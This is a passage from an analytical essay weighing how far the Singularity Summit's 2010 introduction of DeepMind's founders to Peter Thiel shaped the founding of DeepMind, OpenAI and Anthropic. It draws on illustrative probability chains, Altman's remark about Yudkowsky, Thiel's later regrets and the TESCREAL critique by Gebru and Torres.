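A two-year delay could have changed a great deal, though. When DeepMind showed a conference audience its program playing the Atari game Breakout in December 2013, it had been hiring for three years. A team that started at the end of 2012 would have had little to show by then, and Google might have recruited its members one at a time. They would still have worked on AI, but perhaps without their own company or any power to set conditions on its sale.

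Hassabis had prepared for a year to meet Thiel, so he was not relying on a lucky encounter. If the 2010 Summit had not taken place, Legg could have asked Yudkowsky to introduce them by email. An email is a worse way to interest a busy investor than a conversation beside his own chessboard, but this one would have come from Yudkowsky, whose work Thiel had been funding for four years.

If there had been no Summits at all, Yudkowsky would still have known both Legg and Thiel, and Thiel had begun giving to the institute before the first Summit. Thiel might have lost interest by 2010 if the institute had held no conferences, but he had other reasons to support it.

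DeepMind's founders would have lost their known route to Thiel only if the Singularity Institute itself had never existed, so the company's funding depended more on the institute than on its conference. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares blur this distinction when they write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they introduced the founders to their first major funder "at a conference we organized".

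### How hindsight tidies the story

The angel investor at Tremendous imagines that he would have turned Hassabis down, so he suggests that investors reserve 10 to 20 per cent of their money for improbable companies. He also plans to ask founders which achievement they are proudest of. He reasons that Hassabis would have mentioned chess, and a good investor would have recognised an exceptional person.

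But the blogger chose his question after he knew the answer. An investor who had refused every AGI company in the ten years before 2010 would have been right nearly every time, as the fates of Webmind and Peter Voss's firms show. He also counts Musk among DeepMind's first investors, though Musk invested two years after Thiel.

Meetings are subject to the same bias. If, for illustration, 800 people at each of seven Summits had each made three new acquaintances, that would have been 16,800 new contacts. One or two of these would probably have turned out to matter even if the Summit were no better than any other conference at bringing people together. Showing that it was better would require comparing it with other gatherings. Sam Altman's conversations with Microsoft's chief executive and with Ilya Sutskever also took place at conferences, but hardly anyone says that those conferences created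 OpenAI.

People who feared AGI helped to finance it. That irony makes the Summit's story more satisfying, and people repeat it for that reason, but it doesn't make the introduction any more necessary to the founding of the labs.

### How fast does dependence fade along a chain?

The case for the Summit's influence on later labs adds more steps, from DeepMind's funding to its sale, OpenAI and Anthropic. Say that one event depends on another if it would not have happened without it. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each of four links has a one in two chance of being a real dependence. The chance that the last event depended on the first is then

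½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16, or about 6 per cent.

Other figures give very different answers.

| Link | Even odds | All strong | One weak | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's funding depended on the 2010 introduction | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Google's purchase depended on that funding | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| OpenAI's founding depended on the purchase | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Anthropic's founding depended on OpenAI | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
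| **Anthropic depended on the introduction** | **6%** | **66%** | **7%** | **15%** |

All these numbers are guesses, but the last column is the closest to the evidence. The first figure is low because DeepMind's founders had other ways to reach Thiel and could have waited for other investors. The third is moderate because Google already employed Hinton and his students, so Altman had a case for a rival lab even without DeepMind. The other two are high because Google could not have bought DeepMind if it had never been founded, and Anthropic's founders were leaving OpenAI in particular. Changing only the first figure to 0.1 gives a result of 5 per cent, and changing it to 0.6 gives 29 per cent.

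One unlikely step makes the whole chain unlikely, as the third column shows. Even if every step sounds likely, it can still be unlikely that the labs' founding depended on the Summit.

The multiplication assumes, however, that the links are independent, and they may not be. Demand for AI may have been so strong that someone would have founded such labs anyway, in which case every link is weak. Or the early field may have been so small that a few people made all the difference, in which case every link is strong. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely, and that each link has a 10 per cent chance of being a real dependence in the first and a 90 per cent chance in the second. Each link still has a 50 per cent chance on average, but the chance for the whole chain is about 33 per cent, more than five times higher than if the links were independent, because the strong links occur together.

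The calculation leaves out three other things, the first of which is delay. Each link covers only whether an event would have happened at all, so a DeepMind that opened in 2012 counts the same as one that opened in 2010. If there was an even chance that the founders would have taken two years longer without the introduction, the expected delay is one year, even if the company would almost certainly have existed eventually. That year matters to anyone who thinks the world needed more time, or less, to prepare for AGI.

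The sum also leaves out changes in a lab's character. With a less patient first investor, DeepMind might have had to sell software for games or hospitals and do its research on the side. That company would still count as "DeepMind exists", although it would be a different kind of company.

The figures above roughly allow for routes that would have led to the labs without the Summit. They don't include routes that led from the Summit's circle to the labs without passing through DeepMind's funding. If such a route had a separate 10 per cent chance of being decisive for Anthropic, the 6 per cent in the first column would rise to about 16. But personal connections in this field are often older than the Summit. Legg told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had known Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, since about 2005, the year before the first Summit, and that the two had talked about AGI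 safety on and off.

### Altman's compliment to Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, Altman posted on Twitter that in his opinion Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". His reasons were that Yudkowsky had interested many of "us" in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces the post.

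The reason about DeepMind is well supported, at least if "helped" means making the introduction. The first is plausible but vague. Altman was fascinated by thinking machines from his youth, and the book that most visibly influenced him was by Bostrom. Altman was there when OpenAI was founded and may know of conversations that nobody wrote down, but when he proposed the lab to Musk in a 2015 email, he gave Google as the reason, not Yudkowsky.

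In December 2022, Yudkowsky told Altman that as far as he could remember they had never met. Whatever influence he had on OpenAI would have come through his writing, which people could read online without attending a Summit, rather than through another introduction at a party.

Altman also had a reason to say it. Yudkowsky had been telling the public that companies such as OpenAI would probably get everyone killed, and Smoking Robot took the post as retaliation. If the best-known critic of AGI did more than anyone to bring it about, his criticism looks foolish, or at least comic. It is also hard to defend the claim that he did more than anyone. Hinton's image-recognition results of 2012 did more than Yudkowsky did to make rich companies want AI researchers, and Legg named ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures behind those results, as something very influential that DeepMind did not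 do.

Yudkowsky has not denied his part in DeepMind's funding. In their 2025 book, he and Soares list the introduction among effects of their institute's work that they now regard with "ambivalence or regret". They quote Altman's remarks about OpenAI in the same passage, but only as something he "once claimed". They are about right to treat the DeepMind link as more certain than the OpenAI one. Being linked with OpenAI was not flattering to Yudkowsky either. Before Altman's post, he had written that the lab's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that the harm it did outweighed everything else the people behind it had done in their lives.

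### Did worry about AI help to create the labs?

Before Altman, the physicist Michael Nielsen made a broader charge. His friend Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, reported it in a 2021 interview for 80,000 Hours, *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*. Nielsen thought one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI was to cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and so speed up AI in general. Berger added that Nielsen might be wrong, and that faster progress might not be bad. But he thought effective altruists had given too little attention to the possibility that Nielsen was right.

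Berger raised it as an example of a general problem: people who try to improve the distant future may not know whether their work helps or harms. He imagined a world in which destroying civilisation is a thousand times easier than protecting it. If one in a thousand of the people who start thinking about the distant future decides to prevent it, spreading the concern could be dangerous even though nearly everyone who hears it means well. With AI, this could happen even if nobody wants to destroy civilisation. Someone who hears that a machine could overpower humanity also learns that it would be enormously powerful, and may decide to build it, either for profit or to make sure that a careful person builds it first.

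Berger had little reason to welcome Nielsen's conclusion. His own foundation, which is close to effective altruism, had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

Nielsen's charge fits OpenAI better than DeepMind. Musk's fear of what Hassabis might do was a main reason for founding OpenAI, and Altman wrote about the danger of AI before he proposed a lab. As a teenager, Hassabis already wanted to build AI, before there was any organised concern about its risks. Effective altruism barely existed as a movement in 2010, so "concern about AI risk" better describes what DeepMind's founders shared with Yudkowsky.

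Even where warnings did contribute, silence would not necessarily have been better. One defence of Yudkowsky compares him to Einstein, whom few people blame for Hiroshima even though he published the theory of relativity in 1905. Without the warnings, others might have built the same machines a few years later without anyone having thought about how to control them. This defence is strongest for publishing ideas, which anyone can use. It is weaker for an introduction to an investor, which is a favour to particular people with a particular plan. Yudkowsky could have declined to make the introduction without withholding any of his ideas.

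### What does Thiel regret?

Thiel has second thoughts too, but almost the opposite ones. He explained them in a talk to the Oxford Union, a student debating society, and New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes part of the talk. He recalled that when he got involved, about twenty years earlier, people thought AI was somewhat dangerous but were generally hopeful. They expected to have to work hard to make it friendly, and they wanted faster progress. When he got back in touch with many of them around 2015, he said, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast, and the whole thing had become "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp". He thought it had gone from transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings through technology, to something like Luddism.

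As proof, Thiel read out an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI's goals match people's. Yudkowsky suggested helping humanity die with slightly more dignity instead.

Thiel's chronology is doubtful. By 2003, two years before he met Thiel, Yudkowsky already thought that making a superintelligence friendly would be hard. Thiel remembers the institute as wanting to go faster, which sounds more like the institute when it opened in 2000 than when he funded it. After 2003, Yudkowsky mainly became less hopeful that anyone would solve the problem in time.

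Thiel's language has since become religious. The New Statesman (2025) quotes him as saying that regulating AI "hastens the antichrist". According to *EA as Antichrist*, a summary of his views on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thiel believes that the Antichrist will promise peace and safety while creating a stagnant world state, and that AI is the only promising technology for escaping stagnation. People who want to restrain AI for the sake of safety would therefore be helping to bring that state about. The argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't expect an Antichrist or who rejects the claim about AI, but it builds on the complaint about stagnation that Thiel made at the 2009 Summit.

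Yudkowsky and Thiel, who were both part of the 2010 introduction, look back with some displeasure. Yudkowsky regrets that his institute helped a company advance AI, and Thiel complains that the institute stopped trying to advance it. Their regrets aren't evidence about what would have happened otherwise. Both men also have an incentive to remember the institute as important, because Yudkowsky led it and Thiel funded it.

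### Were founders who feared AI better than the alternative?

Some people who worry about AI think things could have gone much worse without DeepMind and OpenAI. They argue that the leading AI groups would have grown up inside banks or large technology companies whose managers had never considered that AGI might be dangerous. Another version of the argument is that if serious work on AGI had begun five years later, researchers would have started with much more computing power, because computers get cheaper every year. Progress might then have been more sudden and left less time to react.

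Legg offered some evidence for this view but would not commit to it. He said that DeepMind was the first AGI company and had always had a safety group, which he thought had given safety some credibility as a subject. He called DeepMind's overall effect on safety hard to judge because nobody knows what would have happened without the company.

The later record of the risk-aware founders offers much evidence for the other side. Google and Microsoft paid for most of their research, so the founders did not keep the large companies out. Hassabis wanted a single cautious project, but the people he trusted with his plans started a rival. According to Mallaby, as quoted in the first *Book review*, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard the company's plans at a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, then used what they had learned against Hassabis. In 2022 OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT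 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Five months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime".

Founders who feared AGI still ended up racing to build it, partly because they feared one another. But a race among companies with safety teams may be safer than a race among companies without them. We can't settle the question without knowing who else would have led, and how soon.

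Some people think commercial incentives would have produced roughly the same companies at roughly the same time without the Summit. Legg leaned towards a similar view of DeepMind's effect on progress. DeepMind could take on bigger projects than academic groups, and its victory at the board game Go changed some people's minds. But the research community was much larger than DeepMind, and he often found that someone else was about to publish the same idea. "Maybe we've sped things up a bit," he said, but he thought much of it would have happened before long anyway. Researchers' curiosity also drove progress. When Bostrom asked Hinton why he worked on AI if he expected governments to use it to terrorise people, Hinton replied that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

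This argument is much stronger for the years after 2012 than for 2010, because profit explains why the race continued better than it explains why a few people started early. In 2012 companies began to pay large sums for researchers who could make neural networks work, and from then on someone was bound to build large AI laboratories, though not necessarily ones that aimed at AGI. Companies had previously avoided such an uncertain goal, for the reasons Barney Pell gave in 2007, and even Founders Fund soon wanted a product from DeepMind. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and most of investors' enthusiasm for general-purpose AI came after ChatGPT.

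Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was inevitable. His reviewer was not convinced, and pointed out that hostile states have agreed to limit nuclear weapons. The reviewer also thought that much of Mallaby's own evidence suggested Altman and Musk started the race for their own reasons. If so, a few personal decisions mattered, including some made well after the last Summit.

### Gebru and Torres on the ideology behind AGI

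In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that the race to build AGI grew out of a family of ideologies, rather than out of a lucky introduction or the pursuit of profit. They call these ideologies TESCREAL, for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Gebru founded the research institute DAIR, and Torres is a former longtermist who turned against the movement.

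According to Jaiswal's summary of the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres studied histories of eugenics, the writings of leading figures, and reporting on the money that connects those figures' organisations. They trace transhumanism to twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Later enthusiasts hoped to improve humanity with genetic engineering and other technologies, and some hoped to replace it with something better. Torres, in *TESCREAL*, adds that people in this movement see a controllable superintelligence as the way to bring about utopia, which gives them a reason to build AGI as soon as they can control it.

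In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru explained how her interest arose. More than ten years earlier, an acquaintance told her that Thiel had given the main speech at an effective altruism conference and urged people to work on AI to save the world. She found it ridiculous, but she could avoid such people until they moved from the fringe to the forefront of the field's funding.

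The Summit's programmes support part of this history. Bostrom, Goertzel, Max More and Yudkowsky all spoke there, and Gebru and Torres place each of them in the movement. They also list Thiel and Tallinn among its funders. But a shared circle of speakers and donors does not show that the ideology was necessary for the labs. Neither Sutskever nor Hassabis came out of that circle. Gebru and Torres concede that people can work on AGI without holding these beliefs. This is fair, but it makes their claim harder to test, because a founder who does not hold the beliefs cannot count as evidence against it.

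Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that the TESCREAL label treats some shared assumptions as a single doctrine. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it costs lives. Both assume that AI will shape the future, just as Republicans and Democrats both assume that voters should choose their leaders, but a shared assumption doesn't give either pair the same programme. Torres answers, in the Truthdig discussion, that the two camps want much the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone.

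Yudkowsky and Thiel disagreed about whether AI should go faster, but both took AGI seriously when most scientists and investors did not, and DeepMind got its money through the two of them. Their shared belief that AGI was possible mattered more to its funding than agreement about what to do with AGI.

Part of the critique does not depend on history. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because tests need a defined purpose. They also say that talk of existential risk lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while avoiding responsibility for the harm their products already do. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* makes the same charge about the phrase "benefiting humanity". If these criticisms are right, the lab founders' concern about safety is not reassuring.

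The Summit has only a modest place in their history. Torres dates the movement to the early 1990s, well before the first Summit, and its great influence in Silicon Valley to about 2015, three years after the last one.
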